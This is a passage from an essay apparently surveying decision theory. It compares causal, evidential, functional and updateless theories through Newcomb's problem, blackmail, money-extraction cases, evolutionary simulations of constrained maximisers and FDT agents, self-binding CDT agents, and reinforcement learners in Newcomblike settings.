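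The ROSE value also depends on when the parties bargain. A baker who has already made a loaf that he would otherwise throw away gets one cent for it. To recover the $1 he spends on ingredients, he has to agree on a price of $1.01 before baking. A UDT customer might still pay $1.01 after the loaf is baked, if the baker could predict this and would not have baked otherwise.

Some games have more than one ROSE value, so the players may have to bargain again over which one to use. The method also doesn't block some conditional threats, in which a player promises harm only if the other refuses a particular demand.

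## The objection that the payoff is there to be taken

Most arguments for passing up payoff depend on how others treat an agent that predictably does so. In a game played once, the agent cannot affect that treatment when it chooses. The predictor has filled the boxes, the twin is deciding in another room, and the proposer has made his offer. Causal decision theorists object that the agent gets more by taking the extra payoff, whatever the other party does, so leaving it is a mistake.

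### More in every row

| Case | What the other party did | Leave the extra payoff | Take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's second box | Filled the closed box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's second box | Left it empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperated | 3 | 5 |
| Twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma | Defected | 0 | 2 |
| Ultimatum game | Offered $1 | $0 | $1 |

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher James Joyce that illustrates the objection. A psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. Last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to take it. Her balance won't change while she decides, so refusing seems to cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

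The responder in the ultimatum game doesn't even need to compare rows, because she has seen the offer. The same is true in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. EDT and CDT agents then take both boxes, and only an agent following a logical decision theory leaves the $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what would happen if someone took only a box that she can see is empty. The natural answer is that she would get an empty box, but he reads Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that she would find a million in it.

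Comparing rows is legitimate only if the choice makes no difference to which row is real. The student who saw no point in studying for his exam ignored this condition. A causal theorist requires only that the act not cause the row. An evidential theorist also requires that the act give no evidence about the row, and a logical decision theorist requires that the row not depend on the output of the agent's computation. The table therefore can't settle the dispute, because the theories disagree about when an agent should use such a table to choose.

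The objection is also stronger in some of these cases than in others. Two copies of a deterministic program can never get the 5 in the table. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred leaves with $1,001,000. In the ultimatum game, every responder who accepts the $1 gets it.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose 100 people take only the closed box and 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group.

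| Closed box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99 people with $1,000,000 each | 1 person with $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 1 person with $0 | 99 people with $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers can ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene quotes a more sober version from Christopher Meacham, that if we expect users of one theory to be generally richer than users of another, we have at least some reason to prefer the first theory.

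But within each row, the two-boxers have $1,000 more. The one-boxers are ahead on average only because 99 of them found a full box, compared with one of the two-boxers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made this kind of reply in 1978, as did David Lewis in 1981. On their view, the predictor filled the box for people it expected to choose irrationally. A rational person usually had no full box to take, and she did the best she could with what was in front of her.

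Defenders of CDT sometimes say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene thinks this is false, because the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, whether or not doing so is rational. He thinks causal theorists should instead accept that rational people end up poorer in this problem.

The averages alone prove little, as defenders of TDT and FDT must agree. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum example, people who avoid gum are much less likely to die of throat abscesses, yet he recommends chewing it. He therefore needs a reason to think that one-boxers' wealth depends on how they decide in a way that non-chewers' health does not.

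Greene treats decision problems like drug trials, in which researchers change one thing and measure the effect. If they assigned acts at random after the predictor had filled the boxes, the people told to take both boxes would get $1,000 more. If they instead assigned decision theories before the predictor examined anyone, the people given a one-boxing theory would get $979,000 more on average. Both trials measure causal effects. In the gum problem, neither trial would show a benefit from avoiding gum, because neither an act nor a theory changes anyone's genes.

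Greene prefers the trial of decision theories. If people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he finds it odd that being rational should hold some of them back. But his argument covers fewer cases than FDT does. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, an FDT agent still takes one box, but the agent's adoption of a theory can't have caused the forecast. Greene says a trial of such a case would test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own rationality.

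### Which problems are a fair test

A causal theorist can argue that one-boxers' winnings don't show that they are rational, because a predictor could reward almost any rule for choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only people who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Those people would get rich, but nobody would conclude that they were rational.

Yudkowsky answers by counting only problems in which an agent's payoff, or its odds of each payoff, depends on the type of decision it makes and not on how it reaches that decision. He calls these problems decision-determined. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor treats all predictable one-boxers alike, whether they follow EDT, follow FDT or simply dislike carrying two boxes. The definition excludes a prize for using the alphabetical rule, because that prize depends on how the agent decides.

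Yudkowsky also defines a narrower class, the action-determined problems, in which a decision affects the payoff only through the act itself. No agent can outperform a CDT agent on these. Newcomb's problem falls outside this class because the predictor responds to the agent's decision before the agent acts.

For the wider class, he describes an agent called Gloria, who works out the payoff of each type of decision and makes the one with the highest. No agent can systematically outperform her on decision-determined problems, but that follows from how he defined Gloria and those problems. CDT is unbeatable on action-determined problems for the same reason. Arbital widens the class again for UDT, by letting the payoff depend on what the agent would have done with other inputs. Each theory does best on the class that matches it, so we can't use its success there to decide which class to use.

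For Schwarz, the difficulty is the word "depends". A causal theorist will say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on both the agent's choice and the contents of the closed box, which the agent can't control. By that standard the problem isn't fair. If an evidential theorist chooses the standard, EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT agents get more in the long run in many fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

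Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely, and their example shows why. Suppose a copy of an FDT agent presses one of two buttons, and other players win $100 if they press the button the copy didn't press. The prize depends only on which button a player presses. But the original FDT agent always presses the same button as her copy, so she always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. The game is fair if we hold the copy's choice fixed, because the rule then treats everyone alike, but it is unfair to the FDT agent if we let the copy's choice vary with hers, because she then has no winning option. So we can't decide whether the game is fair without first deciding whether CDT or FDT is right about what varies with a choice.

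Yudkowsky and Soares suggest testing the CDT agent against a copy of itself instead, but they know of no general method for matching problems this way. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill calls it a weak argument to say that FDT does best on a class of problems nobody can define. He adds that FDT's supposed wins in the standard examples beg the question, because the theories disagree about which choice has the higher expected utility.

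The restriction still excludes prizes for using a particular theory. Some restriction of that kind is unavoidable, because every theory does worse than a rival in some problem. For instance, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to followers of EDT and nothing to anyone else. So "never leave value that another kind of agent would have got" can't be the standard for a decision theory.

### A buyer who could have walked away

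A weaker standard is that an agent shouldn't hand over money when it could walk away and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that CDT agents don't meet it.

A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe that she predicts correctly 75% of the time, and the buyer has no way to randomise that she can't foresee. Whichever box he buys contains $3 only if she was wrong, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and would do better to buy nothing.

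A CDT buyer buys a box anyway. Before he chooses, he assigns probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ to her having predicted that he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box.

1. The first box contains money if she predicted anything except that he would buy it, which has probability *p*₀ + *p*₂. For the second box, the probability is *p*₀ + *p*₁.
2. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
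3. He can't change yesterday's prediction by buying, so he values the likelier box at no less than 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He can't commit himself to not buying, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by turning down both offers.

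Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a case in which a CDT agent turns down a free $1,000. A game show uses a brain scan to predict which of two boxes a contestant will take, and puts $1,000,000 in the other. The scan is at least 99% accurate. The contestant may choose a box at once or first accept $1,000. Accepting the money affects neither the contents of the boxes nor her eventual choice.

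Suppose the scan is 99% accurate and she thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box. CDT values choosing a box now at $500,000, because it treats her present choice as independent of the scan. But it treats a later choice as one the scan has probably predicted, so accepting the $1,000 and choosing later is worth only $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. She refuses the $1,000 and usually wins nothing. Causal theorists say that one-boxers throw away a free $1,000 that makes no difference to the million, and Ahmed says the same of the CDT contestant.

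Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies on behalf of CDT, one of which is that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. But a seller who is right 55% of the time, rather than 75%, can still profit by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the box. People are often that predictable, and anyone who has a deterministic program's code can predict it perfectly.

Tossing a coin would help the buyer if the seller couldn't foresee the result, since he would then find the $3 half the time. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking its favourite box, and the seller can leave both boxes empty if she foresees that the buyer will toss a coin.

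Some causal theorists add a condition called ratifiability, under which an act is rational only if it still looks best once the agent knows he will choose it. None of the buyer's three options meets this condition. If he knows he will buy the first box, the second looks better, and if he knows he will buy nothing, both boxes look full. Schwarz, who accepts a condition of this kind, would have such an agent settle into a stable state of indecision. He concedes that some problems have neither a ratifiable act nor a stable state of indecision, and he isn't sure what to say about them.

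A causal theorist could also defend the $0.20 payment by arguing that an agent's perspective changes over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her forecast, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, but afterwards it takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the agent in Newcomb's problem loses its influence over the box in between, whereas no such change happens between Monday and Tuesday.

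In the most promising repair, the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one under which it does worst. Under one distribution the first box is probably empty, and under another the second is, so he buys neither. By the same rule, Ahmed's contestant would accept the $1,000, because that option guarantees her at least that much. The rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

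These cases therefore count heavily against CDT in its usual form, but they do not refute the dominance objection. Buying a box from the seller doesn't dominate buying nothing, because the box may be empty. A causal theorist can give up the usual formula and still insist on choosing an act whose payoff is better in every row. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, attack dominance more directly with a problem in which they consider a causally dominated act best.

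### Accepting a certain loss

UDT fails the walk-away standard too, at least after the agent has made its observation. In the counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent hands Omega $100 when it could keep the money. MacAskill's case against FDT is much more disturbing.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box she would take, then put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one and put nothing in it otherwise. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor's note says that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

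FDT recommends taking the left box. If the agent's decision function had returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff. FDT violates it, since the agent can see that the left box will kill her and the right box will cost her $100.

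Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking the left box has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of leading to death and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking the right box almost always costs $100. Taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death. Abram Demski defends taking the left box in this way in a comment under MacAskill's post. He argues that UDT gets the most utility in the precise sense that it has the highest expected value according to the agent's prior. He also objects to stating a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. He thinks an agent should be judged by how well it does over the whole process, including the far more common cases in which it finds no bomb.

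Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty left box, a UDT agent can take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. The UDT agent then usually pays nothing and never burns. UDT recommends taking the left box with a bomb in it only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, because the agent's policy for that observation then determines whether there is a real bomb.

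Schwarz makes the same objection with a blackmail case. Someone can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. The victim will never be in such a situation again, so refusing sends no signal to anyone. FDT still tells her to refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar example with numbers. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000, and she can prevent it by paying $1,000. The blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse. Out of 10,000 payers, everyone loses $1,000, for a total of $10 million. Out of 10,000 refusers, nine lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $9 million. An FDT agent therefore refuses even with the letter in her hand. (If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would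 pay.)

Schwarz's objection concerns the nine, each of whom could have paid $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. He meant a nearly perfect predictor, with which a few FDT agents do suffer the loss. A commenter replied that there would be no such people if the predictor were perfect, since the blackmailer would never threaten anyone who would refuse, but that is not the case Schwarz meant.

Another of his examples makes it much harder to say that FDT agents do well even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. He is then more miserable than a CDT agent in his position would be. His own choice didn't help bring him into existence, so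 he can't say that being this kind of agent has benefited him. A defender of FDT could consider how the whole line of fathers and sons fares, but would then have to decide how to compare a miserable life with no life.

### Judging acts or policies

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of which act is right with the question of which decision procedure an agent should have. Checkmate determines who wins a chess game, but a player who wants to win also needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by following the rule "almost never lie" than by calculating the effects of each lie.

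He proposes that CDT evaluate acts, characters, rules and anything else by their effects. Defecting can then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it is better to be someone who cooperates if others can tell what kind of person you are or will meet you again. The same distinction between act and character applies to blackmail. He sees no paradox in saying that the best kind of person sometimes acts wrongly.

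Which decision theory is best also depends on the world. In a society that burned FDT agents at the stake, MacAskill would want his child to follow any other theory. Demski's standard, expected value according to the prior, is more definite, but MacAskill finds it uncompelling. He gives the example of someone who at first thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches and then discovers that she likes hummus more. Judged by her prior, he says, she should still choose avocado.

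Demski has a good answer to this. Even according to the prior, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, so a UDT agent chooses hummus. An agent who follows the prior in this sense still uses evidence. Her choice differs from an updating agent's only when her policy affects what she is likely to observe, or what happens in cases her observation has ruled out.

Schwarz suggests that one can also build a cooperative agent by changing what it wants. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is worth 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, compared with 5 and 4 for defecting. Cooperating then dominates, so a CDT agent cooperates. Likewise, a CDT agent with enough pride will refuse blackmail. These agents would behave much like FDT agents in such cases, though they would still take both of Newcomb's boxes. They don't really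 pass up payoff, because they get something else they value. Changing the agent's values doesn't help someone who wants a purely selfish agent to get as much money as possible.

Both sides agree that one-boxers earn more on average, that the person with the blackmail letter would lose less by paying, and that a CDT agent who could commit itself before the prediction would often choose to act as FDT recommends. Yudkowsky argues that a CDT agent who expected to face decision-determined problems without warning would resolve to do whatever Gloria would.

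They disagree about whether the agent should keep that resolution once it can break it without penalty. Causal theorists hold that the reason to adopt the policy was its effect on the predictor. That effect is now in the past, so they think the agent should take the extra payoff unless something physically stops it. Defenders of UDT hold that the agent is still choosing its policy, and that an agent that would break the policy was never following it. The predictor would probably have foreseen the breach. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on the $1 blackmail from premises that the other accepts.

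## When such agents accumulate more

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT maximises an agent's utility more reliably than CDT or EDT does. One way to examine this claim is to put many agents with different decision theories in the same world, let them interact, and see which kind ends up with the most. This avoids the dispute about what a single agent should do in Newcomb's problem once the boxes are full. But the result depends heavily on how common each kind of agent is and how well they recognise each other.

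### Constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier made an argument of this sort in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "constrained maximiser" cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if she believes the other player is one too, and otherwise defects. A "straightforward maximiser" always defects. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better because only they can gain by cooperating with each other. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing but sometimes get them wrong.

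Suppose that a share *x* of the population are constrained maximisers, the rest are defectors, and pairs form at random. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *a*, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a defector, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability *b* and cooperates, which leaves her with 0 and him with 5. With the payoffs used so far, the average earnings are

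Constrained maximiser: *x*(2 + *a*) + (1 − *x*)(2 − 2*b*) = 2 + *ax* − 2*b*(1 − *x*)

Defector: *x*(2 + 3*b*) + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 3*bx*

The constrained maximisers earn more if *ax* is greater than *b*(2 + *x*), or equivalently if

*a*/*b* > (2 + *x*)/*x*.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *a*/*b* must exceed | If *a* is 80%, *b* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 3 | 27% |
| 50% | 5 | 16% |
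| 25% | 9 | 8.9% |
| 10% | 21 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 201 | 0.4% |

Even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, they must be three times as likely to recognise each other as to mistake a defector for one of them if they are to accumulate more than defectors. This is because a defector gains 3 by fooling one of them, whereas two who recognise each other gain only 1 each. The requirement becomes much stricter as constrained maximisers get rarer, because each then meets mostly defectors and loses 2 whenever one fools her.

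Constrained maximisers earn more than defectors only if their share of the population is above 2*b*/(*a* − *b*). If *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%, that is about 29%. If the higher earners become more common, a population that starts above 29% ends up full of constrained maximisers, and one that starts below it ends up full of defectors. The first constrained maximiser in a population of defectors has nobody to cooperate with and loses 2*b* per game on average. She avoids the loss only if *b* is zero, as it is for FairBot, which never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

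Just below the tipping point, at a share of 25%, the constrained maximisers average 2.05 and the defectors 2.075, both above the 2 that everyone would get if nobody cooperated. The constrained maximisers have gained by cooperating, but the defectors who exploit their mistakes have gained more, so the constrained maximisers still die out. An agent can therefore be right that its policy brings it more utility than defecting would, and still lose ground to its rivals.

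Binmore, who also objected to the twins argument, calls reasoning like Gauthier's the fallacy of the transparent disposition. It assumes that people can commit themselves to a disposition and that others can see they have done so. If looking trustworthy brings cooperation, a defector gains by looking trustworthy. A perfect mimic fools constrained maximisers as often as they recognise each other, so *a*/*b* is 1 and the defectors earn more whatever the shares are. Gauthier answered that constrained maximisers have good reason to become skilled at detecting defectors. That is true, but defectors have just as much reason to become skilled at hiding, and his argument doesn't establish which side will improve faster.

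Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation and still finds it defective as an account of rational choice. He argues that it may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. A newcomer who knows *x* can use the formula above to work out which disposition has the higher expected payoff, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, *x* depends on what they all choose. Someone who expects few others to become constrained maximisers should remain a defector, and if everyone expects this, they will all remain defectors and the expectation will be correct.

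### Hidden preferences and meeting one's own kind

Economists have asked a similar question about preferences. In their models, people inherit what they want and act on it, but how many descendants they have depends on what they actually earn. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how the results change when randomly matched players can see each other's preferences. Any stable outcome must then be efficient, which rules out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If preferences are hidden, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, so only mutual defection can last in that game.

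They also found that even a tiny chance of seeing the other player's preferences can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a newcomer might defect unless she sees for certain that the other player is a newcomer too. She rarely cooperates, but no defector can exploit her, so *b* is zero and she gains slightly however rare her kind is.

Recognition can start cooperation even if it is rare, but it must be reliable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium stays stable, no matter how often players receive the signal. (An equilibrium is strict if any player who switches alone does worse, as a player who stops defecting does here.) With such a signal, *a* is barely greater than *b*, far short of the factor of three that cooperation needs.

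Cooperation can also evolve without any recognition if agents tend to meet others of their own type. Relatives and neighbours deal with each other more than with strangers, so even a rare type may often meet its own kind. Let σ be the probability that a rare newcomer's partner is another newcomer. In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed that selection in this setting favours a type they called *homo moralis*. An agent of this type gives weight σ to what it would earn if the other player acted as it does, and weight 1 − σ to what it earns given what the other player actually does.

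In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating raises the first of these amounts by 1 and lowers the second by 2. She therefore cooperates if σ is greater than 2(1 − σ), or equivalently if σ is above 2/3. An agent who is unsure whether it faces a copy has the same threshold, because the calculation is the same. Even siblings who each inherit their type from a randomly chosen parent have a σ of only 1/2, so they would evolve to defect.

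*Homo moralis* calculates much as a superrational player does, but she has different values rather than a different decision theory. If her σ is above 2/3, she cooperates even with someone she knows will defect, which an FDT agent would not do.

Constrained maximisers need much less clustering, because they can already recognise each other to some extent. If a rare constrained maximiser meets another with probability σ, she averages 2 + σ*a* − 2*b*(1 − σ), while nearly all defectors get 2. She does better than they do if σ is above 2*b*/(*a* + 2*b*), which is 20% when *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%. A small group that mostly deals with its own members could grow this way until constrained maximisers passed the 29% share they need in the wider population.

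### A simulated contest between FDT and CDT

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates FDT agents competing with CDT agents in three games. In each generation, the agents play many rounds and add up their earnings. Then 1% of them reproduce and 1% die, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, another 0.1% switch to a type chosen at random. Topper discusses EDT but leaves it out of the simulations because of its problems and its unpopularity.

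In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors. The defectors stand in for CDT agents. Before choosing, each player gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time.

Topper assumes that FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice. An FDT agent who sees the signal for "FDT" compares what it would earn if every FDT agent cooperated on that signal with what it would earn if they all defected. At the start, cooperating earns more. The agent defects on the other two signals, so it exploits unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does.

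In the second game, a predictor fills two transparent boxes. One always holds 1,000. The other holds 10,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. The predictor is right 99% of the time. In the third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and earns more the closer the guess is to two thirds of the average. FDT and CDT agents compete with agents who guess at random in this game.

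| Game | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | FDT earns 6.8, defectors 6.1, cooperators 3.1 | FDT dominates |
| Transparent boxes | FDT earns 9,910, CDT 1,100 | FDT dominates |
| Guessing two thirds of the average | FDT guesses 21.05, which is exactly right; CDT guesses 23.68 | Settles at 78% FDT and 22% CDT |

Topper also tested the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen payoffs, and FDT agents did well in all six runs. Topper then varied the signal's accuracy. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, they eventually took over.

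When the FDT agents started at about a tenth of the population, they took over only because of mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed near nine to one. Mutation randomly switched agents between types, which gradually evened out the numbers, and Topper reports that the FDT agents began to cooperate when the two types were about equally common. That fits a weak signal better than a strong one, because by Topper's formula, FDT agents facing only defectors should start cooperating at about 6.5% of the population if the signal is 90% accurate, and at about 47% if it is 65% accurate.

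When FDT agents are rare, they avoid the worst of the difficulty that constrained maximisers face. They defect until cooperating is worthwhile, so until then they neither lose nor gain anything, and selection doesn't help them become common enough for cooperation to start.

Much of the result comes from how Topper set up the contest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the signal identifies an agent's type, and a defector passes for an FDT agent only 5% of the time. Defectors never evolve to imitate the signal better. The FDT agents' choices are linked because the program gives them all the same rule. Given those two assumptions, it would be surprising if FDT agents did worse than agents who can't use the link. The simulation shows that a modest signal is enough, and that the gain can persist across many different payoffs. It doesn't show that FDT is better than EDT in this game, since EDT agents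 could also cooperate with each other.

The guessing game is even weaker evidence. CDT agents do badly in it because Topper has them leave all other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average, a simplification described in the paper as rather shallow. CDT doesn't require this, since a CDT agent can predict other CDT agents' guesses without believing that its own guess affects them. If both kinds of agent took everyone into account, and a third of the population still guessed at random, both kinds would guess 20 and earn the same.

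The boxes provide the clearest result, because the first FDT agent in a world of CDT agents benefits at once, without having to meet a similar agent. Even when Topper started with no FDT agents, mutation produced some, and after 200 generations the population looked the same as it did from an even start. If the larger prize is *H*, the smaller one is *L* and the predictor is right with probability *p*, leaving the smaller prize is the better policy when *H*/*L* exceeds *p*/(2*p* − 1). For a predictor who is right 60% of the time, the larger prize must be more than three times the smaller. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. These results assume a predictor who keeps rewarding the same policy, which a causal theorist considers unfair.

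### What selection rewards

Topper's agents play 100 rounds per generation, so their luck largely averages out. But some gains that updateless agents expect can depend on a single chance event. In the counterfactual mugging, agents who pay will almost certainly end up richer than those who refuse if each faces many separate coin tosses. If the whole population instead depends on a single toss and it lands tails, every agent who pays ends up $100 poorer than every agent who refuses. UDT still recommends paying, even though someone who observed only this population would conclude that UDT agents accumulate less.

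A decision theory can also spread without making its agents better off. Schwarz's miserable fathers, who have children because FDT tells them to, would leave more descendants than CDT agents who prefer to stay childless. Selection would fill the world with FDT agents, each less happy than a CDT agent would be in his place. In Topper's simulations, the theory that spreads is also the one that earns more utility, but only because the agents reproduce according to the utility they earn.

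Selection can also produce the right behaviour in agents that don't reason about policies. Someone with an inborn sense of honour keeps a promise because breaking it would feel terrible. Topper suggests that people may have evolved to be trustworthy in this way because others can partly read their intentions. Like Schwarz's proud CDT agent, who refuses blackmail, such a person collects the same rewards as an FDT agent without following FDT. Selection could therefore lead a population to forgo available payoff without giving its members any particular reason to adopt a logical decision theory.

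### A CDT agent that binds itself

A causal theorist can accept that agents with cooperative policies get richer and still keep CDT. Adopting such a policy can cause others to treat an agent better. A CDT agent that foresees this should therefore commit itself to the policy, or rewrite its own program if it can, and collect the same gains.

Topper uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers her a lift in exchange for $1,000, which she can pay only after they reach town. He correctly predicts whether she will pay 70% of the time, and leaves her behind if he thinks she won't. She considers being left there as bad as losing $1,000,000.

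Once in town, a CDT traveller has no reason to pay, so her policy of refusing costs her 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000 on average. An FDT traveller pays, and her policy costs 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,700 on average. But the CDT traveller can work this out in the desert, and she would pay up to $399,300 there for a binding contract that improved her prospects as much as the FDT traveller's policy does. If the contract were free, the two would do equally well.

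The same applies to Topper's transparent boxes. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the predictor examined it would become an agent that leaves the 1,000, and it too would average 9,910. The simulation compares FDT agents with CDT agents that can't bind themselves. So part of FDT's advantage is that its agents get the benefits of commitment without having to bind themselves, which Topper calls "costless commitment". This could matter a lot for people, who need contracts, witnesses and courts to commit, and little for a program that can edit itself and publish the result.

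A CDT agent misses some gains however easily it can bind itself, most importantly those that depend on predictions made before it could commit. Suppose that a predictor scans an agent at eight o'clock and fills Newcomb's boxes, and the agent gets its first chance to rewrite itself at nine. Rewriting can't affect the earlier scan, so CDT gives the agent no reason to become a one-boxer for this predictor, though it does give it a reason to become one for any predictor that scans it after nine. Writers on LessWrong call the resulting agent "son of CDT". It acts much like a UDT agent toward anything its rewriting can influence, and like a CDT agent toward everything else.

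The same issue arises when a CDT program expects someone to copy it and set the copies to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. It should first rewrite itself to cooperate with its copies, because both will inherit the change. If the copies already exist in separate rooms, rewriting one won't change the other, so they defect, whereas copies of an FDT program cooperate in both situations.

The agent must also anticipate the situation, at least in general terms. It could adopt a general rule to act from now on as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, without foreseeing the details. But an agent that has never thought about predictors won't adopt such a rule, and by the time the driver looks at the traveller's face it may be too late. The other side must also be able to tell that the commitment is genuine, so a vow doesn't help the traveller unless the driver can detect it. This limit applies to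 FDT agents as well, because others won't reward a policy they can't detect.

How much these exceptions matter depends on when the predictions are made. People reveal their characters from childhood, long before they study decision theory, and a developer may have tested a program before it could change itself, so most of the relevant predictions could predate any commitment. Among agents that can edit and display their own code before every important encounter, the exceptions would be few, and sons of CDT would earn nearly as much as FDT agents.

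### What learning programs converge to

An agent may also learn how to act by trial and error, without following any theory. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a common kind of reinforcement learner. This program estimates from experience how much reward each act brings and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. In their environments, the reward depends on both the act and the program's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each act.

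Suppose, for example, that a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving looks like a good choice. But if drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, some will cut in front of them, and journeys will take longer. Comparing individual days misses this effect of the car's reputation.

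In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5. The closed box holds 10 with probability *p*, where *p* is the probability with which the program takes only that box. Taking the closed box then earns 10*p* on average, and taking both earns 10*p* + 5. Whatever *p* is, the learner finds that taking both brings 5 more, so it does so more and more often. But its average reward is

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

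which falls as *p* falls. The learner ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it increasingly favours the act that looks best. A policy is ratifiable if every act the learner takes under it is the best one given that policy. Some causal theorists add a similar condition to CDT. In a symmetric game against a player with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. A learner playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copies can therefore settle only on defection. The main exception is a learner that stops exploring early. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a learner that never finds out how much taking both boxes pays may keep taking only one.

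Such learners sometimes do well. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects a traveller to be in. The traveller's best policy is to choose at random, and that policy is also ratifiable. In an uneven version of the problem, where the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found it. In other problems, some learners never settle on a policy.

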